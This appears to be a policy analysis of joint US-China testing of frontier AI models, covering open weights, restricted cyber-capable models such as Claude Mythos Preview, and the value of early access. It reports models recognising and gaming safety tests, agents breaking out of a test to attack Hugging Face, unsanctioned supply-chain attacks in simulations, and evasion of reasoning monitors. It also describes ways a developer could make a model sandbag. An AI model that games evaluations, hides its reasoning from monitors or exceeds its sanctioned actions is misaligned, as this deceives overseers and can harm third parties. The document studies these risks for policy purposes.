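American companies release some open models, but these are usually weaker than their closed ones. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before it launched the closed GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch scores the open model at 140.8 and GPT-5 at 150.0. China therefore learns little about an American developer's best model from its open one.

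Washington would gain more by asking for something it can't download, such as a model before release, one whose weights the developer keeps, or a serious account of the training data. It might also want help with models that recognise when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research laboratory's finding that Chinese models had begun to do this. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning included a remark that a scenario was probably fictional. A model that behaves well because it has recognised the test can mislead even testers who have its weights, and its developer may know from training what triggers this.

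### Chinese models that are closed or late

The argument from openness fails when a Chinese developer withholds a model's weights, as Alibaba often does. Epoch lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, and Qwen 3.6 Plus, from March 2026, as available only through Alibaba's service. In July Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max and called it the most powerful model in the series, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). If Alibaba withholds that model's weights too, American testers will have to send their questions to Chinese servers.

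Other developers publish their weights only after launching the model. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. The American and British institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, without waiting for the weights. They could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, so their estimate of its overall cyber ability is based on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench and has a wider margin of error than usual. They do not state whose servers they used. If the servers were Moonshot's, the company could have read the prompts.

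Even so, they learned a lot in a week. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never gained full control of the target program, which the strongest American models did in about 20 of the 41 tasks. In the simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. Access to the weights would have made these estimates more precise without changing them much.

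Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time, Z.ai arranged for selected security partners to evaluate the model. A joint testing agreement might have made CAISI one of them, and the early access would have been useful because anyone could download the model afterwards and remove its protections.

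The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release, according to the translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认"双线失守"* (2026). That deadline would be ambitious even if the weights were available immediately. If they arrived two weeks late, the first assessment would have to rely on whatever access the Chinese host allowed. Two weeks is also a substantial part of a model's time near the top. The Korea Times reported that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July and ninth by mid-September.

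These delays are short, and most of the leading Chinese models of 2026 ended up on Hugging Face. The larger uncertainty is whether Chinese developers will keep releasing their weights. The House committees found that some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If the releases stopped, the United States would keep every model it had already downloaded, but those would soon be out of date. It would know about as little of China's newest models as China knows of closed American ones, and would have much more to gain from a joint test.

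## A model withheld from the public: Claude Mythos Preview and the Chinese request for access

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. By contrast, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave only selected organisations any access to the model. China could neither download it nor buy an ordinary account, so it could learn about the model only through publications, theft or hacking. A joint test of Mythos Preview would therefore have stayed valuable for months, instead of losing much of its value on launch day.

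Anthropic's staff, who had been using an early version since 24 February, found that it could, without human help, discover and exploit "zero-day" flaws, ones unknown to the software's maintainers, in major operating systems and web browsers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company restricted the model because of this ability, although its own safety policy did not require it to. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks.

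Anthropic gave the model to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to its *Project Glasswing*. They could use it only for cybersecurity. The US government also had access, and Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Hacked the NSA’s Most Sensitive Systems ‘in Hours’* (2026) names the NSA as an early tester. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

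### The request in Singapore

Later in April, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, held a meeting on AI in Singapore. On the sidelines, a representative of a Chinese think tank urged Anthropic officials to give Beijing access to the model. Anthropic refused. La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic* attributes this account to unnamed people briefed on the conversations. Neither Anthropic nor Carnegie's organiser would discuss the request. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington said he was not familiar with the exchange.

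The news alarmed officials at the White House's National Security Council. Some in the administration took it as a sign that Beijing would try every available route to the model. Unnamed American officials also said that the Chinese government had almost certainly approved and directed the message, but the newspaper reports no evidence for this. Their inference is reasonable, since Chinese think tanks that discuss security with foreigners tend to stay close to official policy. However, La Nación says the request was not an official demand. Governments often have people outside government raise an idea first so that everyone can deny it later.

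The request went to a company, and the published account doesn't specify the terms of access requested. The representative may have wanted an ordinary customer account or a few supervised sessions. Anthropic's refusal is therefore poor evidence of how the US government would respond to a proposal for a joint test.

### Unauthorised access and the June order

Clubic's *Un groupe lié à la Chine aurait accédé au modèle IA* reports that a group on Discord, an online chat service, used Mythos Preview without permission for two weeks before Anthropic noticed and cut the group off. Clubic does not connect the Discord group with any government. The incident shows only that unauthorized access was possible, but if private individuals managed it, a state's hackers might have too, so China may have known more about the model than was public.

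In early June Anthropic released two successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was for general sale. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable the models for every customer to comply. Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order.

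The government gave no details in its letter, so its motive is much less certain than the order itself. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company replied that other public models could find the same minor flaws.

Semafor then reported that the order was partly due to fears that a China-linked group had gained access. Clubic's summary of the report adds that the White House did not confirm it, and that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, spoke publicly about ways around the safeguards rather than about China. Anthropic said that officials had not raised China when discussing the restrictions with the company. These accounts can all be true, because a government need not tell a company everything it suspects. Even if officials did fear this, they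 may have been mistaken, so the report does not establish that anyone in China used the model.

The government backed down in stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners" (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026), all of them American (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 stayed restricted while Anthropic worked with the government to add international partners.

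The European Union negotiated for weeks before Anthropic offered it access to Mythos, then lost the offer within days because of the order. Washington would hardly treat a Chinese testing team more leniently, and any agreement on a joint test would need to cover what happens if one government stops it halfway through.

By August, officials in Beijing were worried that the United States could use models like Mythos as offensive weapons, and were asking why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes, according to unnamed people cited in *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times. They said that Beijing planned no immediate action against American developers but was preparing possible responses, such as sanctions, in case Washington acted against Chinese ones. Around the same time, a social media account linked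 to China's state broadcaster proposed that access to future models should depend on how powerful and risky they are. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview on much the same basis, so Beijing may object less to withholding dangerous models than to being denied access itself.

### What Beijing could learn from public documents

Anthropic published a great deal about the model it was withholding. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes the search for flaws in enough detail for another team to copy the method. The researchers place a program and its source code on an isolated system and ask the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, runs the program and tests its guesses. Many copies work in parallel on different files, starting with those the model rates most likely to contain bugs. A final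 copy checks whether each reported bug is real and important.

Chinese developers could try this technique on their own models the same day, without a joint test.

According to the post, a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. One was a 27-year-old bug that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. In another test, the researchers asked models to write exploits, or working attacks, for known flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. According to the system card, almost every successful run used the same two bugs, which makes the result less impressive than it sounds.

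Beijing could also read an outside assessment, the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the hardest hacking challenges in the evaluation. It was also the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But the network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

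Software patches gave Beijing another source of information. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) points out that a patch shows attackers where the original bug was, while many machines remain unpatched for some time. As Glasswing partners patched their products, Chinese analysts could study the flaws the partners had found.

In April, however, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Anthropic had found, and the company kept the details of the rest secret. For some of these it published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document. The hash does not reveal the document, but anyone who later sees the document can check that it matches. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. Outsiders might therefore have to wait until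 20 August to confirm that Anthropic had found a flaw it reported on 7 April.

### How reliable were the published scores?

Outside analysts had trouble working out how good the model was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a margin of error from three to 13 months. The lead was mainly in developing exploits.

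The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. In May, the number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations was 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the searches. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

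Analysts had also been comparing two different versions of the model. In May, UK AISI tested a newer version, which completed the company-network attack in six of ten attempts and a second, previously unsolved simulation in three. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that the model appeared to have gained new capabilities. But according to Epoch AI, Glasswing partners had been using this stronger version since 7 April. A Chinese analyst who relied on the institute's first report would therefore have underestimated the model that American companies already had.

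China could have cleared this up by using the model, or simply by asking Anthropic which version had produced which score.

### Learning about a capability and acquiring it

Access to Mythos Preview would have told China more about the model, but it would also have let China do things it could not do before. The formula for marginal intelligence value covers only the first effect, because it assumes that the actions open to a state stay the same. Let A be the actions open to China without the model and A′ the actions open to it with the model. I is what China already knows, and T is what it learns from access. The total gain then splits into two parts:

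V(I + T, A′) − V(I, A) = [V(I + T, A) − V(I, A)] + [V(I + T, A′) − V(I + T, A)]

The first bracket is the value of learning about the capability (the marginal intelligence value), and the second is the value of acquiring it. If China learns that Mythos Preview can break into a certain kind of network, it can strengthen its own networks of that kind. If it can run the model, it can also break into other people's networks.

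| What China might want | Public documents | Supervised test on agreed targets | Free use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the model can exploit serious flaws | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A check on the published scores | Partial | Yes, with some sampling error | Yes |
| Performance against strong defences | No | Only if the targets include them | Yes |
| New flaws in Chinese software | No | No | Yes |
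| New flaws in American software | Only after a fix | No | Yes |

China would not need the weights to acquire part of what Mythos Preview offers an attacker. Anyone with a description of an unknown flaw can use it to attack until somebody fixes the flaw, even after the developer closes the account. One transcript could therefore matter a lot, whereas a company trying to distil a model needs thousands.

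This also means that the choice of target matters far more than the number of queries, so limiting queries gives little protection. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each of its ten attempts at the network attack, or up to a billion in total. At Anthropic's list price for Glasswing partners, that many tokens cost at least $25,000, more than Anthropic spent on its whole search of OpenBSD. An evaluation of normal size could therefore find dozens of new flaws if the testers pointed the model at real software.

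### The case for refusing

The counterintelligence objection is strongest for a model like this one, because access would give a rival a working tool as well as knowledge. The tool took little skill to use. Carlini and colleagues report that some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a way into a system and had a complete, working exploit by morning. Few organisations have better defences than the NSA, which reportedly used the model to find several vulnerabilities in its own systems.

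Anthropic monitored its partners for misuse but did not block suspicious requests, because people defending software sometimes need to write exploits. If China had received access on the same terms, it would have had something close to a version of the model without safeguards.

Chinese officials argued that they needed the model to find vulnerabilities and protect critical infrastructure. The argument has some force. Chinese Linux users benefit from a Glasswing partner's fix as soon as they install the update, but American companies have little reason to look for flaws in software that only China uses.

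Yet even purely defensive use by China could hinder American cyber operations. Former American officials told La Nación that current officials hope intelligence agencies can use the model to get into sensitive Chinese networks. Chatham House also mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. If so, every flaw China found and repaired would be one fewer for the NSA to use. An American official might want to protect Chinese hospitals from criminals while leaving Chinese ministries open to the NSA, but hospitals and ministries may well run the same software.

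### The case for a supervised test

A government can show a rival what a model does without letting the rival use it freely. If American staff run Mythos Preview on targets both sides have agreed on, Chinese testers can watch it succeed or fail without gaining a new way into anyone's network. The objection to free use is very strong, but it is much weaker against this arrangement.

Supporters can also argue that secrecy itself is dangerous, because a government that cannot measure a rival's weapon may assume the worst and then try harder to steal it or prepare its own attacks. Beijing's reported anxiety in August fits this argument only loosely. Bloomberg's sources described worried officials and contingency plans, but not any decision that better information would have changed.

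A test might not reassure Beijing. Much of the reported worry was about how the United States would use Mythos, which no test of the model can determine. If a test confirmed that the model was as capable as Anthropic claimed, Chinese officials would have more reason to worry. They would be reassured only if it failed against defences like those on important Chinese networks and they believed Anthropic had not weakened it. The better argument for a test is that it would let China focus on the real risks and repair its weakest systems first.

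Chatham House argues that cutting off allies' safety institutes weakens the shared evidence that governments need in a crisis. The June order covered British testers as well as Chinese customers, so if it had lasted, Beijing would probably have lost one of its few outside checks on Anthropic's claims about its newest models.

### Which tests would survive the objection

Sharing the weights would hand over the model. So, in effect, would an account that let Chinese testers choose their own targets, even with a small limit on queries. A visit to Anthropic's offices would avoid this problem, but it would reveal almost nothing about what the model can do.

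The two governments could safely exchange results and general descriptions of test methods. The exchange would add only a little, because so much was already public, but experts could have clarified the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview by talking for an afternoon.

Query access could survive in a narrow form, as a check on a published score. The system card reports that Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 known flaws in open-source software. The model gets a description of each flaw and has to make the program crash. Suppose the Chinese testers pick 100 of these tasks at random on the day. American staff run the model on a machine with no internet connection, which seems wise given what Mythos 5 did during UK AISI's test in July. The testers watch, count the successes and leave without any transcripts. If the true score is 83%, the standard error is

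√(0.83 × 0.17 / 100) ≈ 0.038

The testers should therefore see a score between about 76% and 90% in 19 out of 20 such tests. Opus 4.6 scored 67%, so they could be fairly confident that the model was stronger than Opus 4.6. They would see attacks only on flaws that maintainers had already fixed, and these attacks would be useful only against machines that nobody had updated.

Epoch AI thinks CyberGym is essentially saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. ExploitGym, which contains 898 real flaws and requires the model to take control of the program, would be more informative. It would also produce more dangerous transcripts, so keeping them on site would matter more.

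Chinese testers could bring their own targets so that Anthropic could not prepare for them, but they would then have to show Anthropic their private tasks. American officials would worry that a tester could copy part of a real American program into a target, change the names and use Mythos Preview to find its flaws. If both governments could agree on someone they trusted, that person could write the targets instead.

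Chinese officials said they wanted access to find flaws in Chinese software, but even a well-run test of this kind would not do that. China could send its code to the United States for Anthropic to search, but Beijing would almost certainly refuse, because the NSA might learn about the flaws before China did.

The objection to access weakens as China catches up. In May some American officials thought Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had extended the American lead to between nine months and a year, though others were more cautious. If the House committees are right about Zhipu's newest open model, the lead in building complete attacks lasted only about five months. Once China has a tool of similar strength, letting it try Mythos Preview gives away much less, but China also learns much less and would rather see the successor.

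## Early warning: DeepSeek R1, GPT-6 Astra and what pre-release access would add

Early access to a rival's next model gives a government useful warning only if it improves on the notice the government would get anyway from newspapers, company announcements and technical papers. DeepSeek's R1, which shook American investors in January 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, both came with a good deal of public notice.

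### Two months of notice from DeepSeek

On 20 November 2024, DeepSeek (2024) put R1-Lite-Preview online for anyone to try. It was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and DeepSeek claimed that it matched OpenAI's o1-preview on two sets of mathematics problems. The company said that open models were "coming soon" but gave no date, as The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* pointed out.

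Some people noticed at once. A forum post published that day, *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, said its writer had thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind the leaders and now didn't know what to think. OpenAI had released o1-preview only ten weeks earlier.

DeepSeek released V3, a general model, on 26 December, along with the paper that gave the $5.6 million training figure. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, publicly remarked on the tiny budget the same day. DeepSeek also wrote in the paper that it had used one of its R1 models to improve V3's reasoning. A careful reader could infer that DeepSeek already had a stronger R1 and was using it internally.

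R1 followed on 20 January 2025, 61 days after the preview and on the day of Trump's inauguration. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that DeepSeek published the weights and let anyone use them commercially, and that the November preview had been a smaller model. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, reducing the company's value by almost $600 billion. Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

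Investors seem to have reacted late more because of inattention than because they lacked information. By 27 January, the cost figure was a month old and anyone could have been testing R1 for a week. The main change was that DeepSeek's chatbot had reached the top of Apple's American app store and many more people were talking about it. Some of the selling may have been reasonable, since the app's popularity was new information about demand for cheap models, but government testers would not have learned this from running benchmarks in December.

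The American government's attention is harder to judge, because its intelligence agencies have not published what they knew about DeepSeek at the time. If US AISI had received R1 on 21 December, 30 days before its release, it would probably have found it roughly as good as o1, which it had just tested. Officials would have had a measurement of the full-sized model instead of a company's claim about a smaller one. They would have learned little about the dangers of such a model beyond what they already knew from o1, and nothing about how the stock market would react.

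The government was also slow to publish findings about Chinese models that it could download. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) writes that by June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after the model's release. He adds that the department had finished the technical work well before it published. Officials may have read the results sooner, but hospitals and companies could not. Thirty days of early access would do little for them if the department then took months to publish its findings.

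### Astra's approach

OpenAI gave less notice of Astra, but the notice was more alarming. In late July 2026 Semafor reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would brief Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on the company's latest advanced model. On 31 July the news site The Information named it as Astra, a family of models built to coordinate several agents on hard problems over long periods. The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly building Astra, a model family* reported that OpenAI had not settled on a release date. A reader in Beijing could find the name and description the same day on Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, in 鲍's *报道：OpenAI向美国监管机构演示新一代"Astra"AI模型*.

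A week later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI defines a model as critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. The company had reached this conclusion about Astra the night before. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules.

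| Date in 2026 | Event | What Beijing could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Press reports name Astra | A stronger model for long tasks is coming |
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out the critical level | The model may be dangerous, but there are no scores |
| 1 September | OpenAI places Astra at the critical level | First scores, and a release "soon" |
| 3 September | Rollout begins | Detailed results, including some from an outside tester |
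| 28 September | UK AISI publishes a further test | The model attacks without being asked in some simulations |

Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported that the rollout began 27 days after the August announcement, first to some cybersecurity customers and later to other paying users. The American framework gives government testers up to 30 days. Altman confirmed in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that the administration had reviewed Astra. If that review lasted the full 30 days and ended when the rollout began, it started on 4 August, three days before the public announcement and two days before OpenAI reached its own conclusion.

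Official testers could therefore have known that Astra might be dangerous only three days before anyone who read OpenAI's website, but they could have known how dangerous it was almost four weeks before those readers, because OpenAI published no scores until 1 September.

Beijing got this notice because OpenAI chose to publish. Z.ai gave a similar signal in August when it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking skill. Another Chinese developer might keep such a finding to itself or tell only its own government. Early access would be most useful in that case, but a developer that wants to hide a finding is also unlikely to offer the model for testing.

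### From "cannot rule out" to a measurement

An official who reads that a company "cannot rule out" something does not know which systems to protect. The results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on release day, suggest what a foreign tester might have found in August. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
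|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware (FrontierCyber) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long attack scenarios, solved at least once (CyScenarioBench) | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Breaking out of software that contains or filters programs (Sandbox Bench) | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Working out how programs function without their source code, in four attempts (SRE-Bench) | 68.7% | 99.2% |

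Some of the most useful details are about how long an attack takes. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and supervised it without giving it any ideas. It succeeded after 29 hours, but against a build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official version took another 12 hours. A government that knows an attack takes two days of computing rather than two months can better judge how quickly its agencies need to install browser updates.

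Independent testing also adds confidence to estimates of a model's abilities, and sometimes lowers them. Irregular, a security company that ran the first two tests in the table, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the company's seven hardest challenges. But OpenAI's experts had seen Astra break into a hardened browser and operating system. The results may differ because the targets, the time allowed and the tools differed. An official who had seen only the "critical" label would probably have prepared for a model that could break into anything, while one who had seen only Irregular's results might have prepared too little.

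Testers who can see how a model reached its score also learn how far to trust that score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that some of the browser flaws were in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 recent flaws, on which Astra still did much better than Sol. A Chinese analyst who saw only the 100% score would have overestimated how much of Astra's ability was new skill.

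A developer's tests can miss problems that other testers find. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that when OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead in 56% of runs and Astra in none. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of failures in its tests did not establish that Astra was reliable elsewhere. UK AISI then reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other programs depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported rates of 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol.

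The two findings are compatible, because a model can respect limits in one setting and ignore them in another. The British finding matters more to a foreign government because it concerns damage that Astra might do even when its user means no harm. OpenAI's announcement on 7 August gave no hint of it, and UK AISI published it 25 days after the rollout began. A joint test could have revealed it earlier if the testers had looked for it.

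Even after launch, ordinary customers could not have repeated most of the cyber tests. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give approved defenders access later. The scores it published on 1 September came from a version with fewer restrictions than the one it sold.

### Models that never reach the testers

Pre-release testing covers models that developers intend to release. Developers first use their models internally, some of which they never release.

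In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release a model with that level of mathematical ability for months. A foreign tester with early access to GPT-5, which launched that August, would have missed OpenAI's strongest mathematical model. Anthropic's staff used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it in April 2026.

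In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased model, which OpenAI has never named and has since deactivated, played a key role alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI learned of the attack only a week after it happened. A government waiting to test OpenAI's next product would never have seen the unreleased model, although it had already helped to attack another company. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the incident and the early evidence about Astra had made stronger safeguards during training more urgent.

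Testing can also fall behind training. On 28 August, six days before Astra's rollout, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of the model. Testers who spent August on Astra would have finished their report around the time training resumed on its successor. Altman told Axios a few days later that "much, much, much more capable models" were coming soon. That gives other states some warning, but little they can use for planning.

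Testers can learn even less about military versions from a civilian test. An army could take a commercial model, remove its refusals, train it on classified material and connect it to tools that no civilian tester has seen. The test would still establish a minimum for what a military version could do, but not a maximum. If a company's public model can break into a certain kind of network, its government can probably get a model that does so too. A model's answers also cannot reveal what a government plans to do with it, which may matter more than the test score to an official deciding how worried to be.

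An agreement could cover internal models by tying tests to something other than release, such as a certain amount of computing power or the first time staff use the model widely. OpenAI already blocks internal use of Astra models until they pass an alignment test, so outside testers could step in at that point. But the company would have to let a rival see models that it considers unfinished and may never sell, and the other government would have to trust that it had heard about every one.

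### Choosing what to show

Governments that agree to joint testing would still have to decide which models to include, and each has an interest in leaving out its best. Beijing is well placed to choose. Chinese developers must register public-facing AI products and pass a security assessment before deploying them, as Remler describes, and the rules give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. Chinese officials could therefore know a good deal about a model before deciding whether to let Americans see it. Washington has less control over its companies because its framework is voluntary.

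A state that submits six of its ten models has probably not picked them at random. If it holds back the four most dangerous, the joint tests would describe its AI industry fairly well but miss nearly everything that calls for a warning. A refusal to submit a model might be informative if testers knew the model existed and had expected to see it. They would have known about Astra from press reports, but not about an unreported model at a military laboratory.

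The developer also chooses the test conditions. OpenAI's experts gave Astra its highest reasoning setting and let it direct up to 64 subordinate agents. With a lower setting and a single agent, the same model might have failed the browser test without anyone tampering with it. Two governments could write the settings into their agreement, but the testers would have to know which settings matter before they had ever used the model.

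Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance in a test. A developer can make a model sandbag by placing a hidden instruction before the tester's prompt, or by training the model to fail certain tasks unless the prompt contains a password. The developer can also quietly submit a copy of the model saved during training, before it learned the skill being tested.

Testers can look for suspicious patterns in the results, such as a model failing easy hacking tasks but solving difficult ones. If nobody is hiding a model's abilities, it should fail mostly on the harder tasks. This check won't reveal that testers were given an earlier, weaker version of the model, because that version's results are genuine.

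Testers can also read the model's reasoning, but this check is becoming less dependable. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could avoid detection by the company's monitors when instructed to underperform strategically. It also had more control than Sol over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors in these tests, so the results do not show that Astra deliberately underperforms of its own accord. In joint testing, however, the worry is that a developer might give its model such an instruction. A foreign tester might also receive only a summary of the reasoning, whereas OpenAI's monitors could read the reasoning itself.

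Testers with the weights could briefly train the model on correct answers, which often restores an ability that someone has hidden. They couldn't do this with query access alone. Withholding the weights to protect the model therefore makes it harder to tell whether the owner is cheating.

A state might also want to exaggerate its strength to deter the other side. It could train its model on the test tasks or have experts secretly help it. The tester would then prepare for a threat that did not exist.

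### Working out the lead time

The days of warning that early access adds can be estimated with a short formula:

G = s × r × max(0, a − b)

Here a is the notice, in days before release, that a government gets from access, and b is the notice it gets from its other sources. The variable s is the probability that the rival submits the model, and r is the probability that a submitted version is representative of the real one. The formula takes a maximum because access that comes later than other warnings adds no time.

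Suppose access gives 30 days' notice and other sources give 10, with a 60% chance that the rival submits the model and a 70% chance that the version it shows is representative. The expected gain is

0.6 × 0.7 × (30 − 10) = 8.4 days

These inputs are invented, but the formula shows what the answer depends on. The next table uses the same two probabilities, with values of b from the actual histories of R1 and Astra.

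| What the government wants to know | Notice from other sources | Expected gain from 30 days' access |
|---|---|---|
| That DeepSeek was about to release a strong reasoning model | 61 days | 0 days |
| That Astra might be dangerous | 27 days | 1.3 days |
| How well Astra scored | 2 days | 11.8 days |
| How well the full R1 scored | 0 days | 12.6 days |

Early access would have given almost no extra notice that either model was coming, and up to about 12 days' extra notice of how good it was. The United States also gets some warning of what most Chinese models can do because American models have usually reached the same abilities some months earlier. Remler objects to relying on this lead, arguing that rankings encourage complacency when it grows and defeatism when it shrinks. He argues that officials should ask whether a Chinese model has crossed a particular threshold of danger. A joint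 test could show this directly, which makes it more useful to Washington than the extra notice alone suggests.

The 8.4 days is an average, because a government would get 20 extra days in 42% of cases and none in the other 58%. This would raise the chance of finishing a 15-day repair before launch from zero to 42%, but would not change the chance for a five-day repair, because 10 days were already enough.

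The estimate also rests on generous assumptions. Testers will not have results on the day they receive the model. If first results take a week, access gives 23 days' notice and the gain falls to about 5.5 days. If a rival submits only 20% of its most dangerous models, the gain for those models falls to 2.8 days.

A misleading test can reduce the warning a government already had. In this example, there is an 18% chance (0.6 × 0.3) that the rival submits an unrepresentative version. If a low score then persuades officials to ignore their other sources, they lose 10 days of warning, which reduces the average gain from 8.4 days to 6.6. Officials can avoid this by letting a high score raise the alarm but never using a low score to cancel it. However, a government that never stands down will spend money on false alarms.

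Launch day is also an imperfect deadline for repairs. Criminals need time to get past a new model's safeguards, so repairs made a week after launch still help. But the Hugging Face attack involved a model that was never launched, and all 30 days would have come too late for a threat like that.

### What a government could do with the days

Twenty extra days are useful for work that takes weeks. The times below are rough guesses for a large country.

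| Action | Time needed | Would 20 more days help? |
|---|---|---|
| Alert hospitals, banks and power companies | 1 day | The alert could be more specific, and they would have longer to act on it |
| Install overdue updates on the most exposed systems | 2 to 3 weeks | Yes |
| Check backups and rehearse working without computers | 3 to 4 weeks | Yes |
| Replace old hospital or factory equipment | Over a year | No |
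| Build data centres or train a competing model | Many months to years | No |

Early warning would probably help most with patching. A government that learned in early August that Astra was especially good at attacking browsers could have told its agencies to install browser updates within a day instead of a month, even without knowing which new flaws Astra would find. Hospitals could postpone risky software changes and keep someone on duty to restore backups, and banks could restrict remote access to their payment systems.

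The agreement would have to allow the tester to warn others. If the tester must keep its findings secret, it can't easily warn thousands of hospitals, and an alert that mentions only "a possible increase in cyber risk" is easy to ignore. The two governments could agree on the wording of an alert before the test, or let each side name the type of software at risk without naming the model.

The expectation that the rival's models will keep improving is enough reason to start longer projects, so a month's notice of one model hardly matters. An official who wanted more data centres because of R1 should already have wanted them in November 2024.

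A home government with early access can press the developer to limit a release, but a rival lacks that leverage. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the administration, which already knew about the abilities of OpenAI's next model, asked the company to limit its release. OpenAI agreed to a limited rollout, though Altman told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. If Chinese testers had seen the same results, Beijing could have prepared its own networks and asked Washington to slow the release, but it could not have made OpenAI wait.

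## Permitted inspection against satellites and seismographs: the 1988 nuclear tests and Open Skies

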